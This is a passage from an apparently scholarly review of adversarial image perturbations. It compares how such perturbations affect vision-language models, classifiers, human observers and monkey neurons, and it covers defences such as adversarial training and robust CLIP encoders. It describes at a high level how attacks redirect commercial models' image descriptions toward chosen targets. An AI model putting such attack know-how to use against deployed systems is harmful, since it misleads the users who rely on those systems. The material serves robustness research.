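Capacity also doesn't explain why an altered picture carries a coherent meaning. A 50-token caption contains about 850 bits, so a picture with 615,000 bits of choice has ample room to specify one, but specifying an output is different from conveying what it means. An optimized vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a passage word for word. But when Tarasov and colleagues put the vector before the plain text of the same passage, the model's accuracy at choosing a plausible continuation fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

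Embedding matching differs in that a model it misleads can still reason sensibly about the target. Having many adjustable pixels helps the attacker reach the encoder's representation of the target, but the model must already have learned that representation and what tends to go with the target.

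## Whether the perturbations also influence people

Whether a perturbation shifts people's judgment toward the target is separate from whether they notice it. One person may see grain in a photograph of a dog and find it no more like a harbor than before, while another may see nothing wrong and still lean toward "harbor" when forced to choose.

### How often people notice a perturbation

Zhao and colleagues mixed 25 images that M-Attack-V2 had altered with 25 unaltered ones and asked people to label each as perturbed or clean. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, participants identified 42% of the altered images and mislabeled 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and mislabeled 6.9%. Since half of the images were altered, a "perturbed" label was correct about 95% of the time at the larger budget and 80% at the smaller one. People could therefore often tell the two kinds of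 image apart, but they seem to have answered "clean" whenever they were unsure.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images each, told them that half were perturbed, and asked them to pick those 20. The perturbations came from four attacks, all at 16/255. The participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, and about 30% of those from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. These last two attacks, which mislead commercial models most often, were the hardest to notice.

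*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a larger survey, in which 330 people saw photographs of birds, some unaltered and some perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They missed almost all of the smallest perturbations but flagged most images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, about three times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found at that size.

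Several differences between the studies could explain this. Redgrave and Czajka first showed participants examples of clean and perturbed images, so people knew what to look for. Four fifths of the images in their survey were perturbed, and each photograph appeared in all five versions, which made comparison easier. They also computed each perturbation on a single classifier, and such perturbations may look different from M-Attack-V2's.

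Neither study supports calling perturbations of 8/255 or 16/255 "imperceptible", although Zhao and colleagues use the word for adversarial attacks in general. Someone who isn't looking for alterations would probably overlook many of them, but that is a weaker claim than saying they can't be seen. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) more carefully describes its own perturbations as "small, but not strictly imperceptible". They change an image about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, by the paper's measures of visual similarity.

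### Brief glimpses

To test whether perturbations mislead people, researchers have to compute them on networks and see whether they transfer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, did this with ten image classifiers. They gave the networks an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of each picture, because human eyes see less detail away from the center of gaze. The perturbations pushed images of cats toward dogs, spiders toward snakes and broccoli toward cabbage, or the reverse, and changed each pixel value by at most 32/255 of the full range.

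In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns meant to cut short further processing. They then chose between the two classes. At this speed, they made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence could show up as a change in their error rate.

Any noise might cause more errors by spoiling the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down. Flipping it kept the amount and texture of the noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the originals succeeded on 57% to 89%. People were also less accurate with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, and 23 of the 32 who sorted vegetables. The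 evidence for spiders and snakes was weaker.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations made people more likely to choose a particular class. For example, they altered a photograph of an airplane toward either "cat" or "dog" and made people choose between those two wrong answers. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the photograph had been altered toward more than half the time. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

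People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may protect people. Alternatively, people with more time could be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations that these networks don't help researchers find.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that other researchers had made to fool classifiers and asked them to guess how the classifier had labeled each one. Many were abstract patterns or colored static that a classifier confidently labeled as familiar objects. Others were altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D models with altered surfaces. In most of the experiments, more than 80% of people did better than chance. The result was similar when the researchers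 instead asked "What is this?" and offered the same labels.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure doesn't show how often people agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person who matched the machine only twice counted as doing better than chance. Half of those who matched it once counted too. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement from the same data:

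| Images | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Colored static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine digits to choose from | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

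People still agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. To find out why, Dujmović and colleagues changed the labels that people could choose from. For example, the classifier labeled a glowing orange curve a volcano. Among random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that fits, so the researchers instead offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit. Across ten patterns, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were chosen to fit the pattern. Guessing would give 25%. People seem to have ruled out labels that obviously didn't fit, without seeing what made the classifier so confident.

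Agreement between networks did little to improve agreement with people. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random labels, but less often than chance when they were competing labels. The researchers also made new static-like images, each with a single network. People matched these to the network's label no more often than chance, and they did not do reliably better on any single image.

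The test was hard because the researchers chose the most tempting competing labels they could find. But the classifier was more than 99% confident with all of those labels available, so it did respond differently from people. The results also show that images can fool many networks without fooling people. They are weaker evidence about attacks on vision-language models, which make small changes across a whole photograph. The altered digits are probably the closest comparison in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and people guessed those only slightly better than chance.

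Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda. They pointed out that such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so a failure to see the gibbon might be due more to the limits of screens and eyes than to people's concepts. They expected that people would tend to judge that an image resembles the target when the noise is visible and misleads many systems that recognize ordinary images well. Perturbations at 16/255 against commercial models largely meet these conditions. However, the patterns that fooled at least nine networks also met them, and whether people agreed with the networks depended on which other labels they could choose from.

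Zhou and Firestone also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. The classifiers in these experiments had to pick a label and could not express this difference, so "bagel" might only have meant that bagel was the closest match. A vision-language model can describe a picture as faintly resembling a harbor, so when it describes the scene as an actual harbor, the closest-match explanation is much less convincing.

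### Small perturbations and unlimited time

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the human tests closest to the attacks on vision-language models. Its first experiment reanalyzes the brief-exposure study by Elsayed and colleagues, so it is not a separate replication. In the reanalysis, at a perturbation size of 32/255, people's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones.

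Part of this difference may have come from perturbations that covered important details. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test of cats and dogs with 50 new people and no time limit. They still made more errors with the original perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). Flipping a perturbation moves its strongest parts away from the details they had covered, so some of the extra errors could have come from lost information about the cat, without the perturbation making the image look more like a dog.

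The next three experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. People could look for as long as they liked before answering a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not determine which one people chose. The perturbation budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Attacks on commercial vision-language models usually use the two largest.

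Veerabadran and colleagues computed the perturbations on six image classifiers together, and randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture at each step. They did this because online participants would view the images on different screens and from different distances. M-Attack and its successors also combine several networks and random views, but are designed to mislead other models.

In the first of the paired tests, 389 people compared two versions of a photograph that already showed the class being tested. For example, one perturbation made a photograph of a cat more cat-like to the networks, and the other made it less so. Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the version perturbed toward the class 53% to 55% of the time (95% confidence interval), where chance is 50%. The question is easy to understand, but the result might only mean that one perturbation sharpened the cat and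 the other blurred it.

A second group of 396 people saw photographs that did not show the class in question. One version of each had a perturbation toward that class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The bias toward the unflipped version was 5 to 7 points. That version also looked more distorted, but a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing it for that reason.

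The third test gives the best evidence that people responded to the target. Another 389 people saw two versions of a photograph side by side, each altered toward a different class, such as an omelet pushed toward "cat" and toward "truck". They had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their answers changed with the question, and the bias was again 5 to 7 points. Anyone who simply preferred the sharper or more distorted image would have picked the same one both times. Neither version of the omelet looks much like a cat, so different people may have interpreted the question differently, which would tend to weaken the effect.

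The bias grew with the budget, but it was already reliable at 2/255 in all three experiments. Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually missed perturbations that small. So people may respond to a change they would not identify as a perturbation, although no participant took both kinds of test.

### Edges and shape

The effect might depend on how closely a network's design resembles the visual system. To test this, Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which were inspired by animal vision, with self-attention networks, which process images in patches, as many vision encoders do. Both kinds were trained on the same images and were about equally accurate.

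When people again compared perturbations toward two different classes, they chose the intended version 51.5% of the time for perturbations computed on the convolutional networks and 52.5% for those computed on the self-attention networks. Both figures were reliably above chance, but there was no clear difference between them. The biases were smaller than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because the researchers computed each perturbation on two networks instead of six.

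The difference was larger when Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two kinds of network directly. They used each kind to alter a photograph toward the same class, with a perturbation size of 16/255, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. People chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention networks relied on shape somewhat more than the convolutional ones, scoring 46.9% versus 41.7% on a standard measure of shape bias. The self-attention networks' perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph.

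People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. Edges therefore explain little of the variation between images, and the two kinds of network differ in other ways too. Still, the result suggests that people may respond to a perturbation that slightly changes the outline of an ear, for example, while a fine texture may have little effect on them.

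Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, such as the way edges and textures usually occur together. On this account, a network can learn such patterns from photographs without being built like a brain.

### A shared direction and a large difference in size

People in these experiments favored the target over another class, so human vision must pick up at least some of the signal. This contradicts the simplest version of the alien-features reading, on which people would have no reason to favor the target.

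But the perturbations influence people much less than they influence networks. In the test with two target classes, people chose the intended version in 52% of cases at a perturbation size of 2/255. A network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to compute the perturbations chose it in 85.3%. If the perturbation settled some choices and the rest were random guesses, it would have settled 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

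People usually give much more weight to the visible object than to a faint pattern over it. This could explain why Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered image, even at 16/255. It explains less of the gap in the paired tests, where both versions showed the same object. Some people may not have paid attention, which would move the results toward 50%, and eyes are less sensitive than networks to tiny differences in contrast. The remaining gap could come from features that people don't use or from interference inside the networks. The experiments do not show how much each contributes.

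Across images, people's bias was also only weakly correlated with that of a network not used to compute the perturbation, with correlations ranging from 0.13 to 0.29 in the three paired experiments. Noise in human answers lowers such correlations, but these figures give little reason to think that people and networks were responding to the same parts of each perturbation.

Forced choice can also reveal a sensitivity that has no effect on ordinary viewing. A person who must pick which of two omelets is more cat-like may believe they are guessing and still be right slightly more than half the time, even though they would never describe either omelet as a cat. Some studies let people decline to choose. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes the answer "Cannot tell", so that a lucky guess does not count as recognition. Forced choice can detect a weak shared signal, while an option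 to decline shows whether people think they recognize anything.

How researchers make the perturbations probably also matters. Elsayed and colleagues show a perturbed picture of a cat that looks less like a dog when they use fewer networks to compute the perturbation. This is only one picture, but Menn and colleagues likewise found recognizable shapes when they averaged perturbations over 270 networks. People might respond much less to a perturbation computed on one network without random views. The results of Veerabadran and colleagues therefore apply best to perturbations designed to transfer.

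Some small perturbations change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at 8/255 on a classifier that combines several versions of an image at different resolutions. After one attack, most people saw a road where the original showed a house. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also found that common attacks could fool people who had enough time to answer. Reznik and colleagues note that images optimized on adversarially trained networks influence people too.

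Such cases make it harder to say what counts as a model's mistake. Elsayed and colleagues treat an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. If most people see a road in the altered image, a model that reports a road has arguably answered correctly. Most attacks on commercial models do not raise this problem, because people still see what the source image showed.

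### The missing test for vision-language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether perturbations made against vision-language models shift people's judgments toward the attack's target. The study by Zhao and colleagues measures only whether people notice the perturbations. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closer. In its experiments, 154 people judged images with edits optimized to sway the choices of vision-language models, but those edits did not have to stay within a small perturbation budget.

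The paired method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could use M-Attack-V2 or O-Attack to alter one copy of a dog photograph toward a harbor and another toward a kitchen, then ask people which copy looks more like a harbor. They could compare the answers with those of a commercial model that was not used to make the perturbations. Asking other people to describe a single copy would show whether anyone mentions the target unprompted.

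The bias might well be larger than 5 to 7 points at 16/255, because these attacks often leave visible traces of a particular target picture. Testing the coarse and fine parts of each perturbation separately would show whether people were responding only to those traces.

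## What adversarially trained models share with human vision

If ordinary models are fragile because they use features that people don't, adversarial training should make a model depend more on the features it shares with people. Perturbations that still fool the model should then affect people too, and experiments suggest that they often do.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues write the goal as

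min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, y is the correct label of image x, and E is the average over the training images. The maximum is an inner search for the most damaging perturbation δ, and the minimum is an outer update of the weights.

The inner search can only approximate the maximum. Like the attacks themselves, it repeats a gradient step,

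δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L)),

where α is the step size and "clip" enforces the limit ε. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. The training program then updates the weights so that the network gives the altered image its original label, and searches again with the new weights. These extra calculations make each training step about nine times as expensive.

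Their best classifier was trained on 500 million small images, most of them synthetic. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 73.71% under attack at 8/255, where an ordinary network classifies almost none correctly. Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks also accept a lower-dimensional set of images as one concept. Neither result shows that robust networks use the same features as people.

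### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by computing perturbations using four versions of the classifier ResNet-50. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially with perturbations of length 1, 3 or 10 (the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1). In the experiments, 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

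Most of the comparisons used perturbations of length 30 or less. A perturbation of length 30 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture changes each color value by about 20/255, slightly more than the 16/255 common in attacks on commercial models. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers estimated that random noise of length 30 does not impair people's recognition of images.

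Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's answers, much as earlier studies had found. Perturbations from the network trained at length 3 led people to give answers that didn't match the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed these perturbations at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The ordinary network's perturbations had no such targeted effect. The disruption was about the same at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so it did not depend on a brief glimpse.

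These perturbations may be easy to see. A limit on length lets the optimizer concentrate its changes, for example by shifting a tenth of the values by about 62/255 each. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, point out that at lengths above 20, pasting in a target object is enough to fool people. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence that barely noticeable changes can mislead people.

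But the same size limit applied to both networks, so the size of the perturbations doesn't explain the difference between them. Gaziv and colleagues also blended the source with a photograph from the target category, which had no effect on people's choices at lengths up to 30. When the perturbations came from the network trained at length 3, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9, or 6/255 if spread evenly.

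This is probably because a network trained to ignore faint patterns is hard to fool without changing something larger, such as the shape of an ear, which people also see. The match with people was still incomplete, since they typically needed perturbations about twice as long to make as many errors as a second network of the same kind. Training against longer perturbations did not always help either. Perturbations made with the network trained at length 10 disrupted people's answers less efficiently than those made with the network trained at length 3.

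### When the model's mistake is also a person's

If an attack on a robust network changes what people see, the network's new answer may not be a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which an attack had fooled their best classifier. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled each altered image and rated their confidence. The researchers called 727 images invalid, meaning that at most one of the four gave the original label and no person gave it with confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same label as the classifier.

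The researchers estimated average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 test images correctly. They also fitted formulas that predict how robustness grows with the size of the network and its training data, and these level off at about 90% too. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time.

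Leaving out the invalid images raised the classifier's score only to 79.49%. People could still recognize about 1,900 altered images that the classifier got wrong, so invalid images account for less than half of its errors. The estimate is rough because the three human raters were familiar with the project and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. The comparison also favors people, since nobody had optimized the perturbations against them.

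### Sensitive neurons in a monkey's brain

Researchers can also compare networks with the brain. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognize objects. If r(x) is a site's response to picture x, and σ is how much its responses normally vary between pictures, its sensitivity is the average over pictures of

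max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ,

where δ may have at most a given length. The same formula works for a unit in a network.

To find effective perturbations, the researchers fitted a network to the recordings and attacked it. They then showed the altered pictures to the monkey, refitted the network to its responses, and repeated this over six days. The smallest perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second. A better model would probably yield more effective perturbations, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound.

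The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Even perturbations of length 1 had an effect, though they are smaller than the change from black to white in a single pixel. When people judged whether two successive pictures were identical, they detected such perturbations with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

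Slightly larger perturbations, of length 4 on average, made a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as to pictures from its most preferred one. For example, one site that preferred pressure gauges responded just as strongly to altered pictures of dogs. The altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred category.

Guo and colleagues ask how monkeys can see so reliably with such sensitive neurons. They suggest that either perception is less robust than it seems or an unknown mechanism corrects the errors.

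Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that this is a puzzle only if a few neurons determine which category the animal sees. If the brain reads the category from a large population, the fragility of single neurons is not evidence of how robust perception is. For example, if the brain used the average of 1,000 neurons, a large change in one neuron's response would move the average by only a thousandth as much. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, but Guo and colleagues had not tested this.

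The objection seems right, and it also applies to single units in a network. But it doesn't explain away the vulnerability of vision-language models, because attacks on them change the final description as well as the activity of individual units.

### Steering groups of neurons

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups of about ten sites in three monkeys. The team recorded responses to natural pictures on one day, fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses overnight, and used it to design perturbations for new pictures. The next day they tested whether these perturbations produced a chosen pattern of activity.

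In one experiment, the researchers tried to raise the response of one site at a time while leaving six others unchanged. Responses at the three targeted sites rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations of their normal responses. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times per second reached an average of 514. Responses at the untargeted sites usually changed little. For more complex patterns, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change.

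The network must therefore capture part of how the monkeys' neurons respond to small changes in a picture. It was far from a perfect copy, since it consistently predicted stronger and more precise effects than were measured. The researchers did not compare it with an ordinary network, but Guo and colleagues had done so when choosing a model for their own recordings. A ResNet-50 trained at length 2 did best on all three of their criteria, including how well its perturbations affected the neurons before any fitting.

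Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible, and suggest that many patterns of neural activity may correspond to the same perception. They did not test what the monkeys saw, so the results are evidence of shared sensitivity in part of the visual system but do not show that the monkeys would mistake one object for another.

### Equal predictions, different weak points

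A model can predict brain activity well without responding to small changes as the brain does. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. They fitted many networks, including a version of CLIP, to the activity of regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. The networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

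The models differed much more clearly under perturbations of length 5, which people in a pilot test did not notice. These perturbations greatly changed the ordinary models' predictions, sometimes pushing them beyond the range for any real photograph, but changed the adversarially trained models' predictions much less. Random noise of the same size had little effect on any of the models.

McNeal and Ratan Murty then tested whether a perturbation computed on one model changed the predictions of the others. Perturbations from ordinary models had little effect on other models. Those from robust models generalized better, especially to other robust models. This attack was much weaker than those on commercial chatbots because it took only a single gradient step on one model.

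When the researchers let each perturbation grow until it had a fixed effect on its own model, the robust models' perturbations also became visibly meaningful. Those for the face region made pictures look more or less like faces, and those for the place region turned people into parts of the background. The ordinary models' perturbations produced no visible change, but they were much smaller, so the comparison is uneven. Gaziv and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 experiment by showing people perturbations of equal length from both kinds of network.

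The researchers did not scan people's brains while they looked at the altered pictures. They can show that models with equal predictions respond to different small changes, but not that the robust models respond to the same changes as the brain.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Adversarial training also works on the encoders that vision-language models use. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which needs no labels or captions. If φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ the one in training, FARE minimizes the average of

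max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

over the training images. The inner search pushes the altered picture's embedding as far as it can from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered picture, and the update pulls it back. The embeddings of ordinary pictures therefore stay roughly where they were, so the new encoder can replace CLIP in a finished model such as LLaVA. The training took only about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's had.

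Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, using 25 pictures for each text and 10,000 optimization steps per attack. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, every attack succeeded with the original encoder and none succeeded with a FARE encoder trained at that budget. Perturbations computed on a model with the original encoder also had almost no effect on LLaVA's captions when LLaVA used a robust encoder.

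The robust FARE encoder was less accurate than CLIP on ordinary pictures, averaging 61.1% as a classifier on 13 image collections, compared with CLIP's 73.1%. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, CLIP's accuracy fell to zero and FARE's to 32.4%. The difference on ordinary pictures varied widely between collections. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.7% on one collection of common objects but fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures dropped from 37.1% to 27.6%.

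Later work tried to lessen this drawback. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides adversarial training with text, which FARE does not use. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust it can become. They instead built LLaVA around encoders adversarially trained on huge numbers of image-caption pairs, and trained the rest of the model to fit those encoders.

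The table compares three encoders of the same size. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions, and higher is better. The last two columns show results under the strongest attack at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, unaltered | Question accuracy, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Question accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 54.6% | 1.1 | 0% |
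| FARE | 87.6 | 48.5% | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| Large-scale adversarial training with captions | 96.1 | 51.9% | 41.6 | 25.9% |

Much of FARE's drop in performance on ordinary pictures therefore seems to come from brief training on a limited set of pictures, rather than from robustness itself. A model can describe ordinary pictures almost as well as one built on CLIP while being far less fragile. But even the most robust encoder in the table loses more than half its caption score under attack.

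Adversarially training the rest of the model did not make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way with the original CLIP, the caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack fell to zero. With the robust encoder from the last row of the table, the same training raised the score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. The projector and language model apparently cannot learn to recover information the encoder has lost.

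### Closer to human judgments of similarity

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether robust encoders represent pictures more like people do. The main test uses NIGHTS, a collection of human judgments about which of two pictures is more similar to a third. The pictures differ in features such as pose, color, shape and the number of objects. An encoder matches a human judgment if it gives the chosen picture the higher cosine similarity to the third.

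Adversarial training improved agreement for every CLIP encoder the researchers tested, by about 3 to 7 percentage points, even though the training used no human similarity judgments. It also made the encoders' embeddings easier to interpret. When they started with a gray image and optimized its pixels to match a photograph's embedding, the robust encoder produced a recognizable version of the photograph, while ordinary CLIP produced noise. Fort and Whitaker had obtained recognizable images from ordinary CLIP only by changing how the optimizer built them.

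Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features and so gives more weight to meaningful ones. The alien-features reading predicts this, and the loss of accuracy on many image collections also fits that reading. Less interference between features might also improve similarity judgments, but that should matter less on unaltered pictures. However, the improvement is in fairly general visual similarity, and Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers still often disagree with people about categories.

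Croce and colleagues also trained encoders directly on the human judgments in NIGHTS, without perturbing the pictures. The table shows the rate of agreement with people for one CLIP design. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training after CLIP's original training | Unaltered pictures | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (FARE) | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| Human judgments | 94.8% | 0.5% |
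| Adversarial, then human judgments | 95.3% | 80.8% |

After training on human judgments, the ordinary encoder agreed with people almost as often as the robust one on unaltered pictures, but it remained almost completely fragile. A model can therefore agree closely with people on such pictures whether or not it is robust. Learned visual categories need not be extremely fragile, but ordinary training does not remove the fragility, even when the model learns directly from people's judgments.

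## Fluent descriptions and the visual encodings behind them

A vision-language model can describe a photograph much as a person would without having encoded the scene much as a person does. The language model writes the description, and it has learned from text what usually goes with a harbor or a dog, so it can add plausible details that the vision encoder never supplied. It can also leave out details that the encoder did supply.

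### Describing pictures that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models with questions about images that were never attached. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, science and everyday scenes. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions that are common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions included license plate numbers, expiration dates and diagnoses. When repeatedly asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis.

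Four leading models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the wording of the questions, so a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence of a good visual encoding.

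Even when a picture is present, a model's expectations can override it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an essential part from pictures of familiar objects and tested ten models. The models tended to report the missing part as visible, sometimes even when an external tool had indicated that it was absent. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models give the same answer to a classic visual illusion even after the picture is altered so that the correct answer changes. An unchanged answer can also hide the effect of lost detail. When Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, degraded or covered parts of pictures, models often kept their answers, even where their internal support for the correct answer had weakened.

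Asadi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the exact rates may differ for their successors. In July 2026, Guo, Qian and colleagues reported that models still filled in what one would expect to see.

However, this habit cannot explain adversarial redirection. In Nie and colleagues' ostrich example, all 19 printed answers described people on an elephant. Neither the ostrich nor a request to describe the picture would lead a language model to mention an elephant, so the altered vectors must have conveyed one. The answers differed on minor details, some of which the language model could have supplied without visual evidence. A redirected description is therefore much better evidence about the main subject of the encoding than about its details.

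### Where visual detail gets lost

Some details are already missing from the encoder's output. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for them by searching large photo collections for pairs of pictures whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but whose embeddings from DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, had a similarity below 0.6. The researchers called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote simple questions about the visible differences in 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V still trailed people by more than 50 percentage points.

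Developers have long since replaced those models, so their scores are out of date, but the evidence about CLIP is still useful. The differences it missed fell into nine groups, including direction, number and viewpoint. Larger encoders of the same type improved on only two groups, color and the state of an object. For two open models that used a CLIP encoder, accuracy across the nine groups correlated with CLIP's own accuracy at more than 0.7. Nine groups are few data points, but the correlation suggests that the encoder's failures led to errors in the models' answers.

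CLIP-blind pairs are the reverse of adversarial examples. The encoder produces nearly the same embedding for two images that people can easily tell apart, whereas in an adversarial pair it produces very different embeddings for images that look almost identical to people. Training on captioned photographs could lead to both. Recording which way a dog faces does little to help an encoder match images to captions, because captions rarely mention it. Learning to ignore optimized perturbations doesn't help either, because ordinary photographs contain none.

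Other details reach the language model and then go unused. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared complete vision-language models with their own encoders. The matching tasks involved finding which of four marked points in one picture corresponded to a marked point in another. To test the encoder, the researchers picked the point whose patch vector was most similar to that of the point being matched. To test the complete model, they showed it both pictures and asked a multiple-choice question. They also asked the question with a blank image. The table gives the results for a model built on CLIP.

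| Task | Guessing | Read from the encoder | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a part on two different objects | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Find the different object among three or four | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |
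| Choose the painting in the same style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

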